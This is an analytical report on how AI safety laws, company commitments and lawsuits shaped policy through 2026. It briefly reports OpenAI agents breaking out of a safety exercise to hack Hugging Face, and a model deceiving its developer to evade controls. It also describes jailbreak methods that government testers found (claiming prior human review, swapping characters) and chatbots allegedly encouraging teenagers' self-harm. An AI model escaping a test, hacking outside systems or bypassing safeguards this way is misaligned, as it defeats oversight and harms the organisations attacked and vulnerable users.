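Large developers had to publish a safety plan by 1 January 2026. Anthropic issued its compliance framework in December 2025. OpenAI relied on its Preparedness Framework, which it had first published two years earlier. OpenAI's plan led to the first public accusation that a company had broken the Act.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had supported SB 53, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the framework therefore required protections against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that these protections were needed only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with the ability to act autonomously for long periods, though it conceded that the wording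 was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). California's attorney general, who alone can enforce SB 53, told Fortune that his office was committed to enforcing state law, but by early December he appeared to have brought no public case.

The dispute is useful evidence even without a ruling. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety policy risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had misled consumers. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its policy, which also gives companies a reason to write vaguer ones.

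The larger test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), state officials concluded that the hack fell below the reporting threshold. The Act defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Theft of a model and loss of control over one count only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it reaches 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, counts only if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

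One of the September 2025 cuts may explain part of this gap, because it limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. SB 1047's broader definition would have counted a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, and the July hack might have met that test. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill. Illinois had adopted California's definition only weeks before the hack, so its definition has the same gap.

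In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the Act by covering models still in training or testing and requiring developers to watch for models that break into other organisations' systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Constantin notes that the company had once opposed the law. OpenAI published the request ten days before the legislature's session ended, which left almost no time to act on it that year. Meanwhile, a coalition of 15 states, which the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office joined, demanded answers from OpenAI. Pennsylvania has no frontier AI law that might have required OpenAI to report, so it relied on public pressure.

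Developers file incident reports confidentially with California's Office of Emergency Services, so nobody outside the state government can yet count them. The office's first anonymised summary is due to the legislature in January 2027, and the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due at the same time. The Act may therefore have changed what companies tell the state without any public evidence of the change.

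### Persistence or existing practice

Advocates can credit persistence for these laws. They lost in 2024, won a year later with a narrower bill, and then saw two more large states follow. The audit requirement is their best evidence. Wiener included it in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, and again in SB 53, with a start date of 2030, but legislators removed it. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in 2026, although its legislators had been considering audits since at least 2025 and may not have needed California's example.

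Sceptics reply that the laws passed because they required so little. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the Act's requirements were to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Latham & Watkins told developers that if they already complied with California's and New York's laws, Illinois's would require no significant new spending for more than a year.

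The text of SB 53 largely supports the sceptics' view that the law codified what companies already did. Legislators kept the safety plans and model reports, which the leading companies already produced, and cut the audits, the liability and the shutdown duty, which would have cost them more. But the trade groups' letter is evidence against that view, because companies would have had little reason to fight over 15-day incident reports, quarterly summaries of internal risks, whistleblower rules and million-dollar fines if the bill had only codified their existing practices. Those provisions were new, and most of them remained in the final text.

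The disagreement is partly about whether developers would have kept their voluntary practices without a law. Anthropic argued that competition would tempt them to cut back, and a legal minimum prevents that if somebody enforces it. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, so it is unlikely to deter anyone by itself. Bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit by the state probably matter more.

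Persistence therefore got California a law, but most of the law's content came from existing practice. Illinois is the exception because its law requires audits, which Latham & Watkins calls a significant new obligation. The audits' effect will depend on who does them. Few firms have both the technical skill and the financial independence the law requires, and the first audits are more than a year away.

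By early December 2026, the four bills had got this far:

| Bill | Furthest stage reached | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Blocked by veto after passing both chambers | Moderate for company opposition, because Newsom later signed a bill with the feature he had criticised |
| SB 53 | In force, with one public allegation of a breach and no known penalty | Strong for the sponsors in keeping the subject alive, strong for the experts on the emphasis on disclosure, strong for the opponents on the September cuts |
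| RAISE Act | Adopted, in force from January 2027 | Strong for California's law as the model for the final text, moderate for industry pressure on the weaker fines |
| SB 315 | Adopted, with audits from 2028 | Strong for the California and New York laws as models, weak for any one group's part in securing the audits |

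## Voluntary commitments by AI companies

SB 53 and its successors made legally binding several promises that the leading developers had already made. Companies usually make such promises after private talks with a government, so most voluntary commitments result from the work of people in insider roles, though public alarm often determines when companies make them.

1. A government can get a promise from companies much faster than it can pass a law.
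2. Companies that have made a promise in public then change their conduct.
3. Legislators later write the promise into law, and regulators can enforce it.

Speed is the easiest feature of voluntary commitments to confirm. On 21 July 2023, about eleven weeks after Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House. By then, the EU had been working on the AI Act for more than two years.

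### The White House commitments

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders red-team their models, or attack them to find dangers, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They would also protect their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who steals the weights can run the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated sound and images, publish what models can and can't do, research the risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

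The promises had no deadlines, and companies said they would keep them until regulation covered the same issues. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any released when it was signed, so companies could agree to it quickly.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no tests, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to the staff who need it. Two researchers separately applied every test to all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole research team settled the rest.

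The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%. Half of them made no audio or image models and got most of those points automatically, but the other eight still averaged 84%. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report that average as both 17% and 22.9%, and the individual scores fit the lower figure. Eleven companies scored zero, three passed two of the three tests, and the remaining two can have passed only one each, which makes 8 of 48 possible points, or 17%.

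Companies scored zero on anything they did not disclose, even though only one of the eight promises was to publish information. A developer could guard its weights well but, for good security reasons, say little about how, so the worst score, for weight security, may partly reflect secrecy. The scoring was generous elsewhere, as when Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms hides abuse from investigators.

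The scores, like preference attainment, can't show that the promises changed anything. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since capabilities sell products. They also suspect that the first signatories were already closer to meeting the commitments before they signed.

### Bletchley, Seoul and the safety frameworks

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Four large developers agreed there to let governments test their models before release. Governments needed people able to do the testing, and Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week. More than five months later, in late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four developers had still not given the British institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's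 *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

At the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, a promise that outsiders could check more easily. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Mistral AI in France, Naver and Samsung in South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI in China.

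Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) calls for each framework to set out when a severe risk would become intolerable, how the company would keep risk below that threshold, and what it would do if it could not. In the extreme, companies would not develop or deploy the model at all.

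Four more companies joined later. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that have published none, including Mistral, Zhipu and Inflection. It adds that IBM only summarised its existing practices and Samsung covered only AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the original 16 had therefore done what they promised.

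Anthropic and OpenAI had both published frameworks in 2023, so they can't count as successes for the summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are better evidence of its influence, because all three published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just as the deadline arrived. These companies had a second reason to write a framework, since drafts of the EU's Code of Practice also called for one, but the Code did not require anything that month.

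The deadline seems to have worked even though the hosts of the French summit had lost interest in it. They had moved the agenda from safety towards adopting AI. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes company frameworks being presented in hotels around the city, away from the official programme. The summit's closing statement only took "note" of the earlier commitments and set no procedure for checking whether companies had kept them.

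### Testing before release in the United States

The testing agreements between AI developers and the US government suggest that promises can have value even without penalties. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. The agreements survived after January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order on AI that had led to the institute, and after his administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

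On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced voluntary testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the two from 2024, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports. That brought the total to five developers, not including Meta. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* explains that the department's AI centre tests in classified settings and studies versions with weakened safeguards to see what a model can do without them.

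Companies did not have to take part in this testing, and someone outside the company can confirm that they did. By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), although that total appears to include public models such as China's DeepSeek. The testing changed at least one product. The centre found that users could get past Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by swapping characters in the text, and Anthropic fixed both flaws. Nobody has publicly shown that a test led a company to delay or cancel a release.

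The agreements probably lasted because both sides gained from them. The new administration cared about national security even where it disliked AI safety as a cause, and the centre's work served that aim. The centre kept testing Anthropic's models even after the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk in March 2026. SecureWorld argues that companies get to help define what counts as safe AI. They may also have wanted to head off stricter rules, because The New York Times had reported the day before the May announcement that the White House was considering compulsory review.

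On 2 June Trump signed an order that invites, but does not require, companies to submit models for review up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. Under a clause quoted in NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the section on testing does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In August, weeks after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, the White House settled the details of testing for hacking ability, but it had not published those details by September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports.

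Since then the arrangement has become harder to assess from outside. Officials had asked staff at the centre, by then renamed again, to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The same Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), says the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The centre also has no permanent basis in law, so a future administration could close it without asking Congress. Companies could leave the arrangement without being fined.

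### The promises of autumn 2026

After that summer's hacking incidents, AI companies made two more sets of promises. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). In early December, the signatories said they would hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and set dates in January for standards on controlling models and for reviews by their boards (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). If they hire the auditors on time, they will have them a year before Illinois starts requiring them.

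The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November, gives no dates. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omitted one of the companies, Sakana AI of Japan. The declaration was still open to new endorsements.

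Developers who signed promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Companies and governments also agreed to share warnings about serious incidents. The most concrete promise is to build ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. OpenAI signed this promise, which carries no penalty, after opposing SB 1047, which would have made a shutdown capability compulsory.

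The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the talks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a French safety group's complaint that the text lacks teeth and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord in September, so they were evidently willing to make promises to some governments.

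### Which promises became law

The table follows six promises from the White House and Seoul texts, and from the testing agreements, into law.

| Promise | Legal duty by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | In force in California, adopted in New York and Illinois |
| Report what models can do | In force in California, as a report on each new frontier model |
| Protect weights from theft | In force in the EU for models with systemic risk |
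| Mark AI-generated content | Part of the EU AI Act |
| Hold back a model whose risks are intolerable | None in California's SB 53. The EU's Code of Practice includes a version for companies that sign it |
| Let the US government test models before release | None |

A law that resembles an earlier promise may have a different origin. EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before the Seoul commitments, and California's SB 1047 already required a safety plan when Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The Seoul commitments therefore can't have given either set of legislators the idea, although they may have made it look less radical.

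The companies' own policies have a stronger claim to influence. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later explained that the policy's aims included prompting other developers to follow and informing laws. It credited the policy with some success on both, naming SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code. The company benefits from that account, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund), written for the research group GovAI, also describes company frameworks as a foundation for the same three sets of rules. Anthropic's account is more persuasive where it admits failure. The company had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and rivals to act together. The tests were too ambiguous for that, and the company wrote that federal talks on safety had not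 gained meaningful traction.

SB 53 mostly wrote AI companies' existing practices into law, but promises that would have let someone outside the company stop a release, or that depended on the government's continued interest, stayed voluntary.

### Whether promises delay law or prepare it

Critics argue that promises let politicians announce an achievement and let companies call a law unnecessary. An opinion column in the Deccan Herald quoted Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, as wanting the 2025 summit to turn the earlier commitments into compulsory safety tests. Congress has not passed a general federal safety law since the White House promises, but this alone is poor evidence that the promises delayed one, because Congress might have passed nothing anyway.

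The events of May and June 2026 are better evidence. Officials were considering compulsory testing while they had a working voluntary scheme to offer instead. On the day the new agreements came out, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised the centre for bringing companies together "on a voluntary basis". A month later the White House chose the voluntary version. However, The Next Web attributes the retreat to weeks of conflict inside the White House, and an administration hostile to AI regulation might have rejected compulsory testing even if no company had signed anything.

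Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports defenders' argument that voluntary commitments are faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see a prototype in use. Safety frameworks fit this description well. By the time California required them, legislators could read several examples, and companies could not plausibly claim they were impossible to write.

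Companies can change their voluntary commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause training. The original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind. The new version also changed a higher security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, from something Anthropic would do alone to a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead.

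Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's policy change at first but came to view it more favourably. They point out that the old policy had an escape clause, and that Anthropic kept all its existing protections and added regular public reports on risk. They still worry that other companies will copy the loosening without the reports. Some had already moved that way, including OpenAI, which revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

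Anthropic's history suggests that a public promise can make a company do something moderately costly sooner than it otherwise would have, but is much less able to make it accept a disadvantage against competitors. The company says that its policy pushed it to build the weapons safeguards it added in May 2025, and it describes their cost as reasonable. In 2026 it withdrew promises that would have been very expensive to keep, before they came due.

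SB 53 does not fully solve this, because a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, so it can loosen its voluntary policy without changing that framework. Anthropic has issued at least four further versions of the voluntary policy since February, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

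### Where each promise stands

| Commitment | Furthest stage reached by early December 2026 | Strength of attribution |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Adopted, with conduct meeting about half of the tests at the end of 2024 | Weak for changed conduct, because the best performers may have behaved this way already |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Conduct changed at some companies, with twelve frameworks published | Moderate for companies that published at the deadline, weak for earlier publishers and for later laws |
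| Company safety policies | Conduct changed at Anthropic, with published frameworks now compulsory in California | Moderate for Anthropic's 2025 safeguards, which rest on its own account, and moderate for the content of state laws |
| US testing agreements | Conduct changed, with five developers giving access | Strong for the access, moderate for fixed flaws, and no public evidence on release decisions |
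| White House Accord, 2026 | Adopted, with auditors due by 31 December | Too early to judge |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Adopted, with no deadlines | Too early to judge |

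## Lawsuits over harm, copyright and automated decisions

A company that loses a lawsuit has to pay damages or obey a court order, while breaking a voluntary commitment usually costs it nothing. Plaintiffs also don't need to wait for an AI law, because they can use older ones. Since 2023, parents, novelists and job applicants have sued AI companies, mostly under laws on defective products, copyright and discrimination. Companies also sue, mainly to overturn state AI laws, as xAI is trying to do in Minnesota.

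A lawsuit can change policy only if someone with a legal injury brings it and it survives the defendant's first attempt to have it dismissed. It can then produce four kinds of result, which differ in whom they bind.

| Result | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A ruling that sets a rule | The parties, and lower courts too if an appeals court made it | A Dutch court's judgment against a welfare fraud system |
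| A settlement | Those who agreed to it, and in a class action the members who did not opt out | Anthropic's payment to authors |
| A change in company conduct | Nobody, so the company can reverse it | Character.AI's limits on users under 18 |
| Pressure on legislators | Everyone the law covers, if they pass one | California's chatbot law |

A settlement is a contract in which the plaintiff gives up a claim, usually in return for money. The judge never decides who was right, so other courts have no ruling to follow, and a rival company that did the same thing owes nothing. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and a judge has to approve any settlement because it will bind people who took no part in the talks. Even then, the only company it binds is the defendant that agreed to pay, though others may choose to change their behaviour after seeing the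 price.

### Two teenagers and their chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after a ten-month relationship with a Character.AI chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had funded the company and licensed its technology. Her claims included product liability and wrongful death. She argued that the company had designed a dangerous product, a claim American courts are more willing to hear than a complaint about what the chatbot said.

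Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers users' right to receive a chatbot's words. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead, including the product liability claims so far as they concerned the app's design. She allowed the company to invoke its users' First Amendment rights, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage".

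The Courthouse News headline *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) overstated the judge's ruling. A law professor's post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, pointed to the words "at this stage" in her ruling, which left the question open. FIRE, a free speech group, called her analysis "cursory" in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* and noted that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case.

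The federal appeals court above Conway never issued a decision, which would have bound trial judges in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Lawyers in other cases can cite Conway's order, but other judges are free to disagree with it.

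The second case is ongoing. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached their son and encouraged him to hide his distress from his family. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also alleged that OpenAI could have cut off such conversations, because it already blocked requests for copyrighted material. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that Adam had broken its terms of use.

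In February 2026 a judge grouped the case with eleven others and paused them all until a single judge could take charge. According to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. By July there were about two dozen such suits, and lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years (Swift (2026), *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). In August the new judge was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers.

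On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the main charge as deception. The states allege that OpenAI told parents and the public its products were safe when they were not, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Private plaintiffs filed five more suits the same week. No court has yet ruled in any of these cases on whether OpenAI broke the law.

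### What the companies changed

Both companies announced safeguards within about a day of being sued. Character.AI said it would direct users to a suicide prevention line if they mentioned self-harm, and it later built a separate model for teenagers. OpenAI published a post about improving how ChatGPT handles people in crisis on the day the Raines sued, and it introduced parental controls a month later. The timing is good evidence that the suits, or the accompanying press coverage, determined when the companies acted. But some of OpenAI's work was probably already under way, because it is unlikely to have devised its plans in a few hours.

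Lawsuits are only one possible cause of Character.AI's largest change. In late October 2025 the company said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By then several families had sued it, the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies in September, and California had adopted a chatbot law. The day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Axios' *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) links the ban to the suicides and to parents' testimony in Congress. Several of those parents were also plaintiffs, so the effect of the lawsuits can't be neatly separated from that of the publicity.

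### From the lawsuits to California's chatbot law

Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 is a better test of what the suits achieved, because almost every step is dated and his explanations are on record.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer dies |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character Technologies |
| 30 January 2025 | Padilla introduces SB 243 |
| 3 June 2025 | The state Senate passes it |
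| 26 August 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| 27 August 2025 | Padilla writes to every legislator about the Raine case |
| 4 September 2025 | Legislators amend the bill on the Assembly floor |
| 10 and 11 September 2025 | The Assembly passes it by 59 to 1, and the Senate gives final approval by 33 to 3 |
| 13 October 2025 | Governor Newsom signs it |

Garcia sued fourteen weeks before Padilla introduced the bill, and he named her son's death as a reason for it. His statement in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) says the danger to children "became evident" when a teenager in Florida died. Garcia appeared with him at a press conference and testified at several hearings, according to Senator Steve Padilla's office's *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*. The committee's staff cited a second incident,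 in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged a teenager to harm a parent. That incident had also become public through a lawsuit, which families in Texas filed in December 2024.

The death might have been enough without the suit, but it became national news only when Garcia sued eight months later. Her case also gave legislators documents to work with. When Garcia (2025) testified before the US Senate Judiciary Committee, she attached her complaint and the company's motion to dismiss it. Padilla's approach resembled that of her lawyers. He told reporters that the bill was about product design that is "inherently dangerous", according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

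Government Technology offers a competing explanation, that teenagers' heavy use of these apps was a driving force for Padilla. It cites a survey in which 72% of teens had used an AI companion, but researchers ran that survey in the spring of 2025, after Padilla had introduced the bill. He may still have been worried about teenagers' use of the apps before then.

The Raine suit gave Padilla an argument for SB 243 at a critical point, though it cannot have prompted the bill, which had already passed the Senate. In his letter of 27 August (California State Senate, 2025), he described the conversations in the Raines' court filings and urged colleagues to keep the bill's coverage of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. He also quoted OpenAI's concession that its safeguards could become "less reliable in long interactions".

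He kept some of what he wanted, including a final definition that covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, whatever the company calls them. This leaves room to apply it to ChatGPT. But the Raine case did not stop legislators from weakening the bill. They "significantly" narrowed its requirements, removed outside audits and delayed its start, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). They also dropped a rule against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals to keep them using the chatbot, and required the reminders every three hours only for minors. Trade groups including TechNet had opposed the bill.

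SB 243, which a lawsuit helped to produce, took effect on 1 January 2026. Chatbot operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, tell minors that they are talking to a machine, and prevent chatbots from showing minors sexually explicit material. The law also makes further lawsuits easier by letting injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243, and OpenAI later announced a ballot initiative on chatbot rules. In *Senator Padilla Condemns OpenAI Effort to Stifle Chatbot Protections*, published by his office, Senator Steve Padilla accused the company of trying to stop anyone from strengthening his law. In 2026 the legislature passed a much tougher bill, SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, by 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, and sent it to the governor. *A Victory for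 Children*, also from Padilla's office, lists the bill's duties, including risk assessments before release, default settings that only a parent can change, and the independent audits that legislators had removed from SB 243.

Legislators in Minnesota, New York and North Carolina also introduced companion chatbot bills in 2025, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers address risks of companion chatbots*. New York adopted its rules that May, as part of the state budget, with a suicide protocol and reminders similar to California's. This weakens Padilla's claim to have passed the first such law, and suggests that a state could pass one without Garcia's testimony in Sacramento. But New York also acted after Garcia's lawsuit, so its example can't show what states would have done without the suit.

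### Authors, publishers and training data

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for training its Claude models on their books without permission. Anthropic relied on fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without consent, especially when the copier uses the work to make something new and does not replace the original in the market.

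In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use because it was highly transformative, and that the company could also scan printed books it had bought. But he found that it had no right to build a permanent library out of more than seven million pirated copies. Authors therefore won on piracy, which a company could avoid by buying its books, but lost on training, the issue that mattered most to them.

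Anthropic still faced large damages for the piracy. US law sets damages at $750 to $150,000 per work, with the maximum reserved for deliberate infringement. For the roughly 482,000 books in the case, that meant at least about $360 million and, in theory, as much as about $72 billion. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval on 20 July 2026, by which time authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the books, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). She rejected objections that the sum was too small, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

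The settlement covers Anthropic's past copying but does not license future training or change other developers' legal position. According to Alsup's ruling, Anthropic had already become wary of pirated copies for legal reasons and had begun buying and scanning printed books in 2024, months before Bartz sued. The general fear of litigation may have changed its conduct more than this case did.

Other judges have disagreed with parts of Alsup's reasoning. Two days after his ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria, in the same federal district, also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but only because the thirteen authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's models would harm the market for their books. He thought that training on protected works without paying would be illegal in many circumstances, and indicated that plaintiffs with better evidence could win. Authors could take the two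 fair use defeats that week as a settled rule, or use Chhabria's opinion to prepare a stronger case.

European courts split in November 2025 over whether a model contains the works it was trained on. In a case brought by the photo agency Getty Images, London's High Court found that Stability AI's image model was not an "infringing copy" because it did not store the pictures. Getty had already dropped its main complaint about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. A week later a regional court in Munich sided with GEMA, the German music rights society. It found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs, that memorising them was a form of copying, and that the EU's exception for text and data mining did not excuse it. Both were first-instance judgments, so neither settled the law even in its own country.

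People are still filing new suits in the United States. In 2026 a federal judge told the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers to sue Anthropic, Apple, Google, Perplexity, Nvidia and xAI separately, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*. Separate suits cost the plaintiffs more and could lead to six different rulings.

Licensing has grown alongside the litigation, and some licences came directly from lawsuits. The clearest examples are in music, where lawsuits plainly helped to bring about licences. Universal Music sued the AI song generator Udio in 2024, and in October 2025 the two companies settled by agreeing on a licence for a new service. Warner Music made similar deals with Udio and its rival Suno the next month. The effect of lawsuits is less clear in publishing. The Associated Press licensed its archive to OpenAI in July 2023,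 before any large news publisher had sued, and HarperCollins was offering authors a share of a $5,000 fee per title for AI training in late 2024, before Alsup had made any rulings. Developers also pay for reliable access and good data, which they would want even with no threat of a lawsuit.

The main statutes on the subject came too early for these rulings to have influenced them. The EU settled the AI Act's copyright duties in December 2023, and California passed a law requiring summaries of training data in September 2024. Authors and artists had been suing developers since 2023, and their complaints may have helped make the case for disclosure.

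### Decisions by software

The most complete court victory came before the chatbot era, against a Dutch government system called SyRI (System Risk Indication). It combined records on people's work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing to flag those likely to commit welfare or tax fraud. The authorities used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods and did not tell people they had been flagged. Several civil rights groups and the trade union federation FNV brought the case.

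On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state could use new technology for it. They objected that nobody outside the government could check how the risk model worked, so nobody could tell whether it was biased or whether the intrusion was justified. They ruled that the provisions had no binding effect. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

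This is about as clear a case of attribution as the subject offers, because the court ordered the result and no new government or budget cut could explain it instead. It is less certain what the judgment prevented, because it ended one badly explained system but left the government free to write a better-justified one. In 2024 the Dutch parliament adopted a law, nicknamed "Super SyRI" by opponents, that lets partnerships of public bodies and companies pool personal data to fight crime and fraud.

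Derek Mobley's case against Workday, which sells recruitment software, has moved far more slowly. Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that used Workday and got none of them. He sued the company for discrimination in February 2023. American discrimination law mainly covers employers, so Workday argued that it was the wrong defendant. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to it. That is the case's most important result so far, because it exposes the vendor to liability as well as its customers.

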